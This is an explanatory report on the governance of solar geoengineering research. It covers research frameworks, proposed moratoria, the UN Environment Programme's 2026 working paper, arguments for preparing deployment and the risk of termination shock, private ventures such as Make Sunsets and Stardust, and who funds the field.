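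The National Academies made a much more detailed proposal for an American research programme, which the US Global Change Research Program, the body that coordinates climate research across federal agencies, would run. Schwarber, of the American Institute of Physics, describes the proposed programme as exploratory. It would cost $100–200 million over five years, or $20–40 million a year. Worldwide funding for the subject was $31 million in 2024, according to the UN Environment Programme's issues note *Solar Radiation Modification* (2025).

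The committee would allow outdoor experiments only if they provided critical knowledge unavailable by other means, The Guardian reported at the time. A researcher would have to show that models, laboratory work and observations of natural events such as eruptions could not answer the question. National governments would issue permits. Researchers and funders would list projects in a public registry and share their data, and scientific journals could help enforce both requirements. A committee of experts under the UN or another international institution would try to anticipate risks and conflicts.

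The programme would also have regular checkpoints and "exit ramps", which are agreed conditions for ending a project or a line of research. An exit ramp is useful only if somebody has written down in advance which result would trigger it, and whoever must then end the work does not depend on it continuing.

The committee wanted to start with national rules because global agreements have usually grown out of domestic law and first attempts at multilateral agreement are often weak. Parson, Corbett and colleagues (2021) called the report a landmark in *The US National Academies on Solar Geoengineering Research and Governance*, and one of them, Adrien Abecassis, expected it to influence other countries.

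The American Geophysical Union, a large society of Earth and space scientists, published an ethical framework for climate intervention research in 2024. Talati finds that it has the same themes as the Oxford Principles: transparency, public engagement, scientific merit, justice and informed decisions. A scientific society can set expectations for its members and journals, but it cannot license or halt an experiment.

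The Royal Society's 2025 briefing draws on a review of existing research principles by Brent, Simon and McDonald rather than adding another code. They found the sets of principles broadly similar. Most recommend insurance or liability rules for damage caused by experiments, and most would exclude commercial interests that might undermine the credibility of the results. The Royal Society thinks governments should now consider moving from voluntary to formal rules, beginning by making a particular department responsible for the subject.

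This agreement is less impressive than it looks because the field is small. Kerryn Brent, who led the review, also contributed to the briefing, as did Talati, who sits on ARIA's oversight committee. In *Solar radiation management*, a history of these efforts, Jinnah and Dove (2025) found that scientists and others in the Global North had largely driven them.

In March 2026, DSG, the American Geophysical Union, the Natural Resources Defense Council and India's Council on Energy, Environment and Water launched the newest attempt to turn the principles into forms and procedures, a voluntary platform for research institutions. DSG's *The Solar Geoengineering Research Governance Platform* describes a charter with "clear red lines", a public disclosure portal that keeps earlier versions of each entry, and outside scientific review for projects that no agency already reviews. Institutions could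 choose which parts to adopt.

The frameworks differ most in who would have the power to say no:

| Framework | Who reviews or approves an experiment | What researchers disclose | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Principles | An independent body assesses the impacts | Plans and all results | Left open |
| National Academies | The national government, through a permit | A registry entry and data | The government, or the funder at a checkpoint |
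| Principles shared by most codes, per the Royal Society | Peer reviewers and risk assessors | Methods, data and funding | Whoever sets the stage gates and exit ramps |
| DSG and partners' platform | Optional outside reviewers | Purpose, methods, funding, conflicts of interest and engagement plans | The institution or its funder; the platform is not a regulator |

Only the National Academies' scheme includes a public authority that could clearly refuse permission to a researcher who disagreed.

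### A moratorium that leaves research free

Several bodies have proposed combining research with a temporary ban on large-scale use. In September 2023 the Climate Overshoot Commission, which included former government ministers from around the world, recommended a moratorium on deployment and on large experiments that risked significant harm across borders. In December 2024 the European Commission's chief scientific advisers recommended a similar moratorium for the EU and said the EU should press for an international one. According to the Royal Society, both groups also called for more research and would permit small outdoor experiments.

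The moratorium and the non-use agreement would both forbid deployment. The non-use agreement would also cut off public funding and ban every outdoor experiment, whereas a government under the moratorium could fund the research needed to decide whether to lift it. The campaign for the non-use agreement objects that this research could make lifting the moratorium more likely. Supporters of the moratorium think a decision made without the research would be worse.

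A rule that treats small and large experiments differently would be hard to draft, because negotiators would have to agree on where to divide them. They could measure size by the mass released, the area affected or the expected cooling. The Centre for Climate Repair's *New paper* (2026) describes a study, led by Ben Redmond Roche, that covers the full range of plausible field experiments and challenges the simple division into small and large.

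Ending the moratorium could be harder still. The Royal Society notes that a moratorium without a time limit can be difficult to lift, even after researchers have reduced the uncertainties and governments have set up adequate rules. If lifting it required everyone's consent, a single government could make it permanent. If it had an expiry date, a government that wanted to deploy would only have to block the renewal.

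The moratorium would also limit what research could show, because it would ban any test large enough to reveal the effects on regional rainfall. Governments would therefore have to rely on models, studies of volcanic eruptions and small experiments when deciding whether to lift it. That evidence could be much better than today's, and it might well be enough to reject a bad design, but it could never provide the proof of safety that the campaign demands.

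### The UN Environment Programme's working paper

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) set out its position in a May 2026 working paper subtitled *Scientific evidence does not support SRM as a viable climate solution*. UNEP found that the feasibility, effectiveness and safety of SAI and marine cloud brightening remain deeply uncertain and that neither is ready for deployment. Models rely heavily on idealised assumptions and are poorly suited to predicting real outcomes. Most of the research has taken place in rich countries, with little involvement from the people most exposed to climate change.

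UNEP's recommendations are milder than the subtitle suggests. It did not recommend a ban, and its summary includes the line "Precaution does not mean paralysis". UNEP wants a comprehensive assessment of risks and trade-offs, research led from within the affected regions, and communities involved in designing that research. It would treat research as a "limited scientific inquiry" under globally coordinated oversight, without diverting money or attention from emission cuts and adaptation.

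SRM360's *UNEP Report on SRM Draws Mixed Reactions From Experts* collected responses from five people, none of them from the non-use campaign. Janos Pasztor, who once ran a climate governance initiative at the Carnegie Council, objected that the UNEP paper's subtitle misrepresents its call for substantially more research. Michael Thompson of DSG called the paper the most specific governance blueprint UNEP had produced. The campaign also read the recommendations largely as a governance blueprint, and objected to them for that reason.

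Kwesi Quagraine, a Ghanaian climate scientist whose work UNEP cites, argued in the same collection that evidence can be too thin to justify deployment without showing that the technology is unviable. He fears that funders will conclude it is unviable and stop supporting African research, while work in richer countries continues. Josh Horton of the University of Chicago challenged UNEP's argument that solar geoengineering does not address the cause of warming, objecting that adaptation does not address it either, yet UNEP supports adaptation. His objection is sound, but UNEP also cites uncertain safety and effectiveness, which are good reasons to say that SAI is not ready, though they do not show that it never could be.

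UNEP's working papers are preliminary, though this one represents its current position, and it does not bind any government. It is also unclear who would provide the globally coordinated oversight that UNEP wants, since UNEP said in its 2025 issues note that it knew of no agreed multilateral norms or institutions for governing this research.

### Whom the rules reach

No binding international agreement specifically governs solar geoengineering research, and by October 2025 no country had set up its own system for regulating it, according to the Royal Society. Several American states had passed outright bans, but these don't provide a way to decide which experiments may go ahead.

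Britain's experience shows that endorsement alone achieves little. The House of Commons committee endorsed the Oxford Principles in 2010, but they never became law. In 2022 a project called SATAN launched a balloon from south-east England that released 400 grams of sulfur dioxide in the stratosphere. The amount was trivial, but open publication is one of the five principles, and the Royal Society could find no peer-reviewed results from the flight.

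Voluntary rules gain some force when a funder makes its money conditional on following them. ARIA will let its outdoor projects proceed only if they meet its requirements on safety, ethics, the environment and community engagement. According to DSG, it has also promised to work towards becoming the first institution to adopt the new platform's practices. The precautions that biologists agreed at Asilomar in 1975 gained force the same way when the US National Institutes of Health made them conditions of its grants.

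But this works only on people who need the money. Talati points out that ARIA oversees only the research it funds. Scientific journals can similarly influence academics, who must publish, but they have little influence over a company that plans to sell a secret product. In December 2025, Talati wrote that Stardust, which answers to its investors, had published no peer-reviewed research and had no outside oversight. The following April, the company released a paper on safety requirements and a voluntary code of conduct it had written itself. Geoengineering News (2026) reported in *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (April'2026)* that critics still complained that the company had not disclosed what its particles were made of. A company can change a code it wrote for itself, and nobody outside has the right to enforce it.

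A national permit would be the most useful rule in any of these frameworks because it would apply to companies as well as universities. A few governments have begun work that could lead to one. In May 2026, an Indian government think tank, NITI Aayog, set up a working group to evaluate the risks and develop a governance framework, according to *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (May'2026)*. The same month, the European Parliament's research service published a briefing, *Options for the responsible governance of research on solar radiation modification* (2026).

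Even a strict national permit system would not cover releases in other countries. The American company Make Sunsets carried out small releases in Mexico before the Mexican government said, in 2023, that it intended to ban such activities.

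## The case for preparing to deploy

Some people want to go beyond research and have aircraft, monitoring systems and agreed procedures ready before a crisis, because a government that began assembling them during one could lose years. Few of them want to start cooling the planet now. They give three reasons for preparing, and each calls for a different programme.

### An emergency brake, a lower peak or a slow start

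The oldest reason to prepare is that the world might need to cool quickly in an emergency. Ice sheets, ocean currents and forests may have tipping points, thresholds beyond which a change continues on its own. If one of them came close, SAI could lower the global temperature faster than any cut in emissions. Crutzen's 2006 essay presented cooling as a possible escape from catastrophic warming, and *Climate emergencies do not justify engineering the climate* (Sillmann, Lenton and colleagues, 2015) describes how the prospect of an emergency then became a central argument for research. The argument works only if someone can see the tipping point coming, cooling would prevent or reverse the damage, and someone has the authority to order deployment.

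Other supporters would use SAI to limit peak warming during a temperature overshoot. A moderate amount of aerosol would hold the temperature down while governments cut emissions to zero and removed carbon dioxide from the air. David Keith and Douglas MacMartin published "a temporary, moderate and responsive scenario" of this kind in 2015. Young (2023), in *Considering stratospheric aerosol injections beyond an environmental frame*, identifies buying time as the key argument of SAI's proponents. This approach doesn't require a warning signal, but it does depend on the emission cuts and carbon removal taking place. Malm (2022), in *The Future Is the Termination Shock*, criticises this "rationalist-optimist" case, arguing that capitalist society remains incapable of dealing with climate breakdown. If he is right, the injections would have to continue indefinitely.

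The most cautious version is a slow start, in which aircraft would release a small amount of sulfur, scientists would monitor the effects, and the programme would grow only if those effects matched the predictions. People who favour peak-trimming often favour this too, since a programme that starts small can still grow to meet an overshoot. This approach assumes that scientists could learn something important from a small programme while it was still safe to stop.

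That assumption is weaker than it looks. Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, estimate that roughly 0.4°C is the most cooling that could end suddenly without a dangerous rebound. Pinatubo's eruption caused about that much cooling, and it was hard to measure. A steady programme's cooling would be easier to measure than a single eruption's, because scientists could average over many years. But changes in regional rainfall would take longer to detect, and by then the programme might have grown too large to stop quickly.

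### What preparation looks like in 2026

The most detailed plan is Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap*, which runs from desk studies to the first deliberate cooling:

| Phase | Main question | Duration | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Foundational knowledge | What can existing evidence show, and where does it fall short? | 2–3 years | $30–75 million |
| 1. Aerosol microphysics | Do small outdoor experiments confirm the processes in the models? | 4–8 years | $70–150 million |
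| 2. Stratospheric distribution | Does the aerosol spread around the globe as models predict? | 4–11 years | $270 million–$1.14 billion |
| 3. Monitored cooling | Do the observed effects match the predictions, and does anything unexpected appear? | Ongoing | Not yet estimated |

If run one after another, the phases before any cooling would take 10 to 22 years and cost between $370 million and about $1.4 billion. David Keith has guessed that a modest programme could begin within a couple of years, but by a much hastier route.

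Reflective estimates that the small outdoor experiments would reduce uncertainty about cooling efficacy by about 25%, and that the global distribution work would reduce it by about 66%. These estimates do not cover effects on rainfall or harvests. The roadmap has separate modelling projects, mostly lasting three to five years, on monsoons, crops, ice sheets and the Atlantic overturning circulation (the currents that carry heat north). It also includes practical work that a pure research programme would not need, such as studies of sulfur supply chains and of whether a new aircraft is feasible.

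Reflective calls its roadmap a plan for reaching an informed decision and includes gates between stages, but the last phase is deployment, described in milder terms. Reflective acknowledges that the roadmap is not a governance framework and wants governance work to run in parallel, so the plan leaves open who would decide to begin the cooling.

Money for preparation comes largely from philanthropists. Advanced Research for Climate Emergencies (ARC), a programme of the American non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy, designs and funds projects on what it calls Earth systems stabilization. The reasoning behind the term, according to SRM360, is that adaptation protects some people but not sea ice, permafrost or ocean circulation, which may destabilise before emission cuts take effect. Martin, Elliott and van Osdol (2026) estimate in *The State of the ARC, Fall 2026* that less than 0.1% of climate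 philanthropy goes to extreme climate risks. They want donors to pay for the early science and demonstrations, which should eventually push governments to provide the money and authority deployment would need.

On 12 and 13 October 2026, ARC brought this field together in Reykjavik for the Global Risk and Stabilization Summit. More than 250 people from six continents attended, according to Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). ARC's *The Global Risk and Stabilization Summit* lists Reflective, the Environmental Defense Fund, the American Geophysical Union and SRM360 among the partners that helped run sessions. The organisers hoped to build the networks needed to expand the field's funding and staff "by orders of magnitude" by 2035, according to SRM360's *The Global Risk and Stabilization Summit 2026*.

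Joshua Elliott, who directs ARC, told Heatmap that "we are screwed" and that the existing approach to climate change could no longer deliver a safe future. But Heatmap found the participants deeply divided over money, governance and deployment.

DSG's *Big ambitions, bigger questions* gives a participant's account of the summit. Nearly every conversation led back to solar geoengineering. Some participants pressed to move faster with fewer constraints, while others wanted credible rules for research. The word "stabilization" is also disputed. ARC had offered travel funding, but people from the Global South and climate-vulnerable communities still made up a small share of attendees. The rights and authority of Arctic peoples had been central to discussions at the much larger Arctic Circle Assembly, held in the same city a few days earlier. DSG found them less prominent at the summit, though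 the Arctic was one of its main subjects.

### Could anyone pull the brake in time?

Scientists have found early warning signals for some tipping points, but these do not show when the tipping will happen. They also depend on the pressure on a system building slowly compared with how fast the system responds. Sillmann and colleagues argue that the climate is warming too quickly for ice sheets, ocean circulation and large forests to give reliable warning. If so, a government would find out only after the tipping had begun. *Climate engineering reconsidered* likewise warns that signals might be unreliable or come too late. By 2015, evidence suggested that warmer sea water had tipped the West Antarctic ice sheet during the previous two decades, yet nobody had declared an emergency.

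Slow systems such as ice sheets show hysteresis, which means that cooling them back to the temperature at which they tipped is not enough to restore them. Governments would have to cool the planet below that temperature, and even then it might not work. Fast changes, such as an abrupt shift in a monsoon, are easier to recognise as emergencies, but they are regional. Dimming sunlight worldwide is a poor remedy for a regional drought and might disturb the rains further.

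To decide how much aerosol to release, a government would also have to rely on climate models that had just failed to predict the tipping point. Sillmann and colleagues reason that such models would respond too weakly to changes in the planet's energy balance, so a government using them would tend to choose too much cooling.

These points count heavily against waiting for a crisis and then reacting, but less against acting early, because moderate cooling might keep a system from reaching its threshold at all. Sillmann and her co-authors object that governments acting early would be taking an unprecedented risk without knowing which emergencies they were preventing or causing. *Climate engineering reconsidered* says a case could be made for cooling before any warning appears, but calls it doubtful that the benefit clearly justifies the new dangers. A programme begun years before any visible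 crisis would also no longer be an emergency brake, so its supporters would have to justify it in the ordinary way, as they would peak-trimming.

### Who declares the emergency

Scientists can measure how fast an ice sheet is shrinking, but measurements alone can't establish that the loss is an emergency. Sillmann and colleagues write that an emergency can only be "declared" rather than "discovered", and that the declaration depends on values and interests as well as facts. SRM360's *Navigating Plan C* notes that no international body has the authority to approve or prevent SAI, so in practice a government that already had the aircraft would probably make the declaration.

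Declaring an emergency changes what people will accept. During epidemics governments restrict civil liberties, and in humanitarian crises foreign armies may enter a country. Sillmann and her co-authors fear that declaring a climate emergency would suspend normal politics in the same way, with coercive rhetoric, shallow deliberation and perhaps military control. Countries that would normally expect a say in the planet's temperature might be told there was no time to consult them.

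Young takes this further, drawing on research about pre-emptive security, in which states act against a threat before it materialises. Climate change is hard for security officials to handle because it has no single enemy and no obvious remedy. SAI would turn it into a problem with a technical solution. Young argues that a powerful state might then deploy SAI whether or not the climate had crossed any scientific threshold, and might race to control the technology first. The argument rests on how states have treated other threats, and nobody can yet test it on SAI. But Lazard finds that states and companies are increasingly pursuing geoengineering for strategic advantage.

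Some supporters of research abandoned the emergency argument long ago. Josh Horton, who defended solar geoengineering against UNEP's criticism, was one of Sillmann's co-authors in 2015. That year he also called the evidence for tipping-point emergencies "contested and unsettled" and asked for a different approach in *The emergency framing of solar geoengineering* (Horton, 2015).

Others also argue from the prospect of an emergency, but propose planning for it instead of improvising. Renaissance Philanthropy's *A bold research initiative to stabilize the Arctic* compares the task to preparing for a flood, which requires both barriers and an agreement on who acts, when and on what authority. It acknowledges that the Arctic has neither. ARC's Arctic Stabilization Initiative has raised $6.5 million to begin work there.

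This is a good reply to the worry about suspended consent, provided the agreement comes first. If governments agreed in calm conditions on what would trigger deployment and who would decide, they would have less excuse to bypass everyone else in a panic. But Martin and colleagues expect government authority to arrive late, after donors have paid for prototypes, so the equipment could be ready well before anyone had agreed who may use it.

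### How likely is a sudden and lasting stop?

Parker and Irvine noticed that researchers had studied the damage termination shock would do but had hardly asked how likely it was, even though many critics think it alone rules out deployment. Most simulations assumed that SAI would mask the warming from several decades of very high emissions and then stop instantly and permanently. That scenario gives a clear signal in a model, but it is the most extreme case.

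They argue that a shock would occur only if the cooling were large, the stop were sudden, and the programme stayed off. They take 0.2°C of extra warming per decade as the tolerable limit, then double it to get the 0.4°C threshold, because only half of the masked warming returns in the first decade. A planned phase-out that added 0.2°C per decade would take 50 years for each degree of cooling. If the programme had lowered peak warming by half a degree, phasing it out would therefore take 25 years, on top of the time spent at the peak.

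Operators could also restart an interrupted programme. After a shutdown, 92% of the aerosol would remain after a month and about half after eight months, and the oceans would delay the warming further. Parker and Irvine conclude that operators would have at least a few months to repair the system or launch a replacement before temperatures rose much. With marine cloud brightening, they would have weeks, because the particles fall out within days.

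So an attacker would have to disable hundreds of aircraft at many airfields and keep them out of action for months, though a cyberattack might conceivably stop a whole fleet at once. Guarded bases in several countries and a reserve fleet would make an attack much less likely to succeed. An economic collapse would also have to be extraordinary to stop the programme. Parker and Irvine calculate that output would need to fall by more than 90% before the programme cost the 20 largest economies over 1% of what remained. They assumed a cost of $12.5 billion a year, which now looks low for a large programme. At $50 billion, the cost would reach 1% if those economies' combined output fell to $5 trillion a year, still a small fraction of their output today.

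Catriona McKinnon, a political theorist at the University of Exeter, replied in *The Panglossian politics of the geoclique*. She accepts much of the physics but thinks the political assumptions are wildly optimistic. Spreading bases across many countries would require governments and companies to trust one another for decades, possibly centuries. A reserve system could double the cost. And states that can afford to restart a programme might not do so, since they have failed to take climate measures they could easily afford.

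McKinnon's most worrying argument is that owners of reserve fleets would have a reason to sabotage the main programme, because any of them could take control of the global temperature if it failed. Rivals could then attack the replacement. A saboteur who wanted control would also want to keep the planet cool, so a single act of sabotage would probably change who ran the programme without causing a termination shock. A long fight among several owners could still cause one.

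McKinnon also points out that dispersal fails if each country makes a different part. If drones came from China, nozzles from Russia and monitoring from Canada, losing any one country could stop deployment. Governments could avoid this by keeping complete fleets in several places, at greater expense.

The two sides disagree less about the facts than their tone suggests. Parker (2018) wrote on a public mailing list that a programme would remain vulnerable if people chose not to make it robust, and that managing the risk must be central to any plan. Parker and Irvine show that governments could make a lasting stop to deployment unlikely. McKinnon gives reasons to doubt that they would, and proposes that planning start from the worst cases. Neither side has an example of a comparable system that rival states have kept running together for a century.

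Parker and Irvine observe that no single country could end a programme that many were able to maintain. But this safeguard also makes unilateral deployment easier, because each country with a complete fleet of its own could start a programme or add more cooling than the others wanted.

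## Private companies, lone actors and private funders

Most philanthropists preparing for deployment expect governments to take over from them. A few entrepreneurs think a company could do more of the work, and sooner. They think governments are too slow, and point out that a government in urgent need of cooling could only choose a system that somebody had already built. According to DW, Yanai Yedvab, chief executive of the start-up Stardust Solutions, thinks the last thing anyone should want is for governments to find in ten years that they need the technology but nobody has finished the engineering. He also says existing philanthropy could not have paid for a programme like his company's.

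The argument about readiness is sound, but it supports public research just as well. The case for companies therefore depends on money and speed. Stardust's investors have put in $75 million, more than any single government or foundation has spent or committed. But foundations have together spent or committed $203 million, according to SRM360's *Who Funds Work on Solar Geoengineering?* (2026), so venture capital is no longer the only way to pay for a large programme.

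David Keith himself made money from selling a carbon removal start-up for more than $1 billion. He told DW that competition works well for products that are easy to test, but he is much more sceptical of private money where everything depends on trust. His only advice to Stardust was not to be a for-profit company.

### Iron, balloons and cooling credits

In July 2012 Russ George, an American businessman, put about 100 tons of iron compounds into the Pacific off British Columbia, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. This was ocean fertilisation, a different kind of geoengineering from solar. Iron feeds plankton, which take up carbon dioxide as they grow, and some of that carbon may sink when they die. A village of the Haida, an Indigenous people of the region, paid for the voyage, hoping to revive its salmon and sell carbon credits. The Canadian government opened an investigation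 when the story came out, after the iron was already in the sea, and the village's company dropped George the following year. Nobody has shown that the iron locked away a useful amount of carbon.

Andrew Lockley, an independent researcher, led project SATAN, the small English balloon release of 2022, which also became widely known only afterwards.

Luke Iseman and Andrew Song turned the same technique into a business. Their American company, Make Sunsets, launches weather balloons that carry sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere, and sells "cooling credits" at $10 each. Each credit represents one gram of aerosol, which the company says offsets a ton of carbon dioxide. *Who Funds and Who Pays*, a study by Sanborn and Sapinski for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, reports that the company took this ratio from public statements by Keith, and that it is unclear whether the company collects any data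 to test the ratio. Sales have been a little over $10,000 a month. Three technology investment firms have backed the company.

The credits are a poor substitute for cutting emissions. The droplets fall out long before the carbon dioxide is gone, so a buyer would have to keep buying credits indefinitely for the same tonne of carbon dioxide. The credits also cost $10 a gram, or $10 million a tonne, whereas Smith and Wagner estimated that aircraft could lift a tonne for about $1,500.

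After the Mexican government announced its planned ban in January 2023, Make Sunsets moved its launches to the United States. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later incorrectly stated that Mexico had banned the company itself, then corrected the statement, according to Inside Climate News' *As EPA Rolls Back Regulations for Large Industrial Polluters*.

On 15 April 2025 the EPA demanded information from the company, which reported that it had released about 0.1 tons of sulfur dioxide. The EPA's *Government Action* page calls this an extraordinarily low amount. The agency was nevertheless reviewing whether it had the power to halt the launches or would need new authority from Congress. Federal law requires anyone planning such a release to report it at least ten days in advance, but the office that receives the reports has no power to forbid the release.

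Make Sunsets dismissed the inquiry as "political theater" in a reply published by SRM360. The company said that its largest balloon had carried 3.1 kg and that the EPA's threshold for negligible emissions appeared to be 100 tons a year. It promised to keep serving its more than 875 customers. Poulin notes launches as recently as February 2026.

Make Sunsets is right that its releases are tiny. If 1°C of cooling takes 8–16 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year, then 0.1°C takes roughly 0.8–1.6 million. By May 2025 the company had released about a ten-millionth of that annual amount. Its launches have affected politics much more than the climate. Poulin reports that researchers and environmentalists largely oppose them because they think the launches discredit more responsible research.

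### Could a crowd do it?

One small company cannot cool the planet, but Reynolds and Wagner, in *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, consider whether a very large number of people could. In their scenario, environmental groups or individuals launch many small high-altitude balloons, perhaps while a sympathetic government ignores the launches or secretly funds them. They conclude that this is technically possible, economically feasible and potentially disruptive to international politics. Governments could find it hard to stop because they would have to track down many launchers instead of grounding one fleet.

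The number of launches required would still make this difficult. With balloons as large as Make Sunsets' biggest, 0.1°C of cooling would require between 700,000 and 1.4 million launches a day. A million volunteers would each have to launch about one balloon a day for as long as they wanted the cooling to last. Bigger balloons would reduce the number, but they are harder for amateurs to handle and easier for the police to notice. Each volunteer would also be paying for an effect far too small to detect.

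Volunteers would probably launch from wherever they lived, and most people live north of the equator. Without a coordinator, they could not easily balance the haze between the hemispheres. In the Royal Society's simulation, an uneven haze moved the tropical rain belt, although that simulation used several times more sulfur.

A government could remove some of these obstacles by secretly supplying the gas, balloons and money. The volunteers would then be cover for a state programme, which seems the more worrying version of the scenario. The fear of a rogue billionaire with a private fleet seems less well founded. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, dismissed it in 2023, and the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a similar finding from a Harvard researcher.

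### Stardust

Stardust wants to sell governments a complete system of particles, dispersal equipment and monitoring tools, and does not plan to act without a government. Yedvab, a former deputy chief scientist at Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, founded it in March 2023 with two other physicists, Amyad Spector and Eli Waxman. Awz Ventures, an investment firm with ties to defence agencies, supplied the first $15 million. Jamie Young (2026) reported in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* that Lowercarbon Capital, a climate investment firm, led the $60 million round of October 2025, and that Exor, the investment company of Italy's Agnelli family, joined it. The company says it has no affiliation with the Israeli government.

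Its early ambitions were much bolder than its public statements. Mathiesen and Hiar (2025), in *The Strange and Totally Real Plan to Blot Out the Sun*, obtained a presentation that Stardust showed to investors in 2023. It set out this schedule:

- 2027: a "gradual temperature reduction demonstration";
- 2028: a possible sale of the company;
- 2030: a large-scale demonstration, with government contracts bringing in $200 million a year;
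- 2035: full-scale global deployment, with revenue of about $1.5 billion a year.

The first stage of global cooling would cost governments around $20 billion a year. The schedule suits venture capital funds, which usually aim to return investors' money within about a dozen years, better than it suits research. Even Reflective's roadmap allows 10 to 22 years before any deliberate cooling. Yedvab confirmed that the presentation was genuine but said the company's thinking had since become more nuanced.

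For its first three years the company worked largely in secret. It asked scientists to sign non-disclosure agreements before it would discuss its technology. Daniele Visioni, a climate scientist at Cornell University, refused to sign and could not get answers to many of his questions. The presentation also revealed low-altitude tests over an Israeli airfield that Stardust had never announced. Stardust told SRM360 that the tests only checked measuring equipment, with materials such as the white smoke used in air shows. SRM360 still counts them as an outdoor experiment in its *Stardust* entry, because they seem intended to advance deployment.

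Janos Pasztor, a former UN climate official, advised Stardust in 2024. He took the work because he thought somebody had to push Stardust to be more open, and he donated his $27,000 fee to the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. His report urged the company to support a moratorium on deployment until researchers understood the risks, and to consider giving control of the technology to a philanthropy. Yedvab replied that companies should not tell policymakers which mechanisms to adopt. Stardust agreed to publish a code of conduct but did not do so until April 2026.

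When the code appeared, SRM360's *Stardust Publishes New Details on Its Climate Cooling Plans* collected reactions. Marianna Linz, head of research at Reflective, found many of the principles reasonable but said Stardust was in "clear violation" of them because it promised transparency while keeping its research secret. Pasztor wanted to know how the company would carry out each principle, especially how its patents would serve the public.

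Stardust answered part of this criticism the following month. *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (Hiar, 2026) describes the particle as a sphere of amorphous silica half a micron across. A second version, which the company says blocks sunlight more effectively, has a calcium carbonate core. Amorphous silica is chemically the same as the crystalline dust that harms stonecutters' lungs, but its atoms are arranged differently, and it has no known risk to people at low doses. Stardust also posted six papers, most with university co-authors, and was submitting them to journals and seeking patents.

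Scientists outside the company can now check its claims, but they have less evidence to check them against than they would for sulfate. The Pinatubo eruption showed what a sulfate haze does in the stratosphere, while no eruption has provided a comparable test of long-lasting silica spheres. Keith considers the particle less well understood than sulfate. Talati objects that a company lacks the authority to define safety by its own standards and then certify that it meets them.

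In September 2026 Stardust still described its work as research and development. It had planned to draw stratospheric air into a modified jet at 18 km and test its particles inside, without releasing them, but SRM360 cites later reports that it has no current plans for outdoor tests. Stardust hopes for government contracts and has hired the law firm Holland & Knight to lobby in Washington for regulation. The law firm did not report $260,000 of that lobbying until journalists asked, and blamed a clerical error.

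Yedvab's promise to leave deployment to governments rules out a private launch, but it would still allow a single government to deploy unilaterally. The company says it will not work with anyone likely to deploy irresponsibly, but it alone would judge who that was.

The business would also earn more if emissions stayed high, because governments would need more particles for longer. Pasztor fears "extortion" by the company once a sudden stop would be dangerous. Yedvab answers that governments already have ways to keep contractors from overcharging. Those work best when the buyer can switch suppliers, which a government probably could, since no one has exclusive rights to sulfur dioxide. But it would need its own aircraft and expertise to switch, which is a good reason not to buy the whole system from one company.

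Campaigners for non-use saw the company as a predictable result of research. After the October 2025 funding round, Bruggink, Low and colleagues asked in *Solar geoengineering for profit* why advocates of the technology were surprised.

### Who pays for the research

Stardust has received more than a quarter of the funding that SRM360 could trace. SRM360's 2026 survey first put total funding through 2025 at $267 million. A correction announced on its *SRM Funding* (2026) page on 11 November removed $9.1 million for a German institute that mostly worked on other subjects and moved $3.7 million of philanthropic money into the period, leaving about $262 million. Philanthropists gave roughly 40% of this, and governments and commercial investors about 30% each. Funding in 2021–2025 was more than ten times that of 2011–2015.

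A few funders dominate. The amounts below include money committed for 2026 and later. They leave out the German government, which was in the original top ten only because of the money that SRM360 removed.

| Funder | Type | Spent and committed |
|---|---|---|
| Stardust's investors | Commercial | $75.0 million |
| UK government | Public | $64.2 million |
| Quadrature Climate Foundation | Philanthropic | $50.0 million |
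| Simons Foundation | Philanthropic | $50.0 million |
| US government | Public | $26.5 million |
| Australian government | Public | $22.6 million |
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | Philanthropic | $16.7 million |
| LAD Climate Fund | Philanthropic | $10.1 million |
| Bill Gates | Philanthropic | $9.7 million |

More than 99% of the money came from the Global North, which also received about 97% of it. China has publicly reported only $1.8 million, though information about its spending is scarce. The total is small compared with the roughly $15 billion that philanthropists gave to efforts to cut emissions in 2024 alone.

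Sanborn and Sapinski reached a lower total of $128 million for 2020–2025. Their count was stricter, using only publicly available sources and ending in September 2025, just before Stardust's large funding round. Annual funding rose from under $6 million to over $60 million in that period. Only 13 of the 43 funders they identified had published any amounts, and Sanborn and Sapinski think the true total is at least three or four times higher.

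Both surveys come from interested parties. SRM360 discloses that its board includes the chief executive of Reflective and the chief of staff of the Degrees Initiative, which funds researchers in the Global South. The Heinrich Böll Foundation opposes the technology and, in its preface to Sanborn and Sapinski's study, called for an end to the funding. The two surveys still show the same broad pattern of rapid growth, a handful of large donors and very little money from poorer countries.

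### Has the money bought influence?

An earlier study by Kevin Surprise and J. P. Sapinski traced funding up to 2020 mainly to technology, finance and a small group of billionaires. Sanborn and Sapinski found much the same in the newer study, where more than half of the 33 foundations and investment firms got their money from technology. They suggest that some of these donors are deliberately protecting their fortunes from rapid emission cuts, which would make energy scarcer for their industries. They note that Quadrature Capital, the hedge fund behind the Quadrature Climate Foundation, held more than $170 million in fossil fuel companies in 2023.

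This motive is an inference, and Sanborn and Sapinski acknowledge that their data cannot establish what funders believe or intend. They also do not compare these donors with those who fund other climate work. Technology has produced many of the largest recent fortunes, so people who made their money in it might be a large share of the donors to any new cause. SRM360 found no evidence that fossil fuel interests were funding work on solar geoengineering.

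Private money has had a clearer effect on who takes part in the debate. About 95% of recorded payments to groups that raise awareness of solar geoengineering or advocate for it came from private funders, while government money went almost entirely to research. Donors may therefore be able to influence policy by choosing which groups can afford staff, without altering any scientific result.

Some donors also have a financial stake in solar geoengineering. Lowercarbon Capital led Stardust's funding round and has supported SilverLining, a non-profit that promotes research. Matt Cohler, a former Facebook executive, invested in Stardust, and his charitable fund supports SilverLining and Reflective. Both investors would profit if the research these groups promote led a government to buy Stardust's system, which gives them a conflict of interest even if neither has ever asked for a favour.

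Donors do not seem to have simply captured the field, though. Cohler's fund and Gates also supported the Climate Overshoot Commission, which recommended a moratorium on deployment. DSG, whose director is one of Stardust's sharpest critics, has received money from several technology fortunes, including that of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Neither survey documents a case in which a donor changed a finding.

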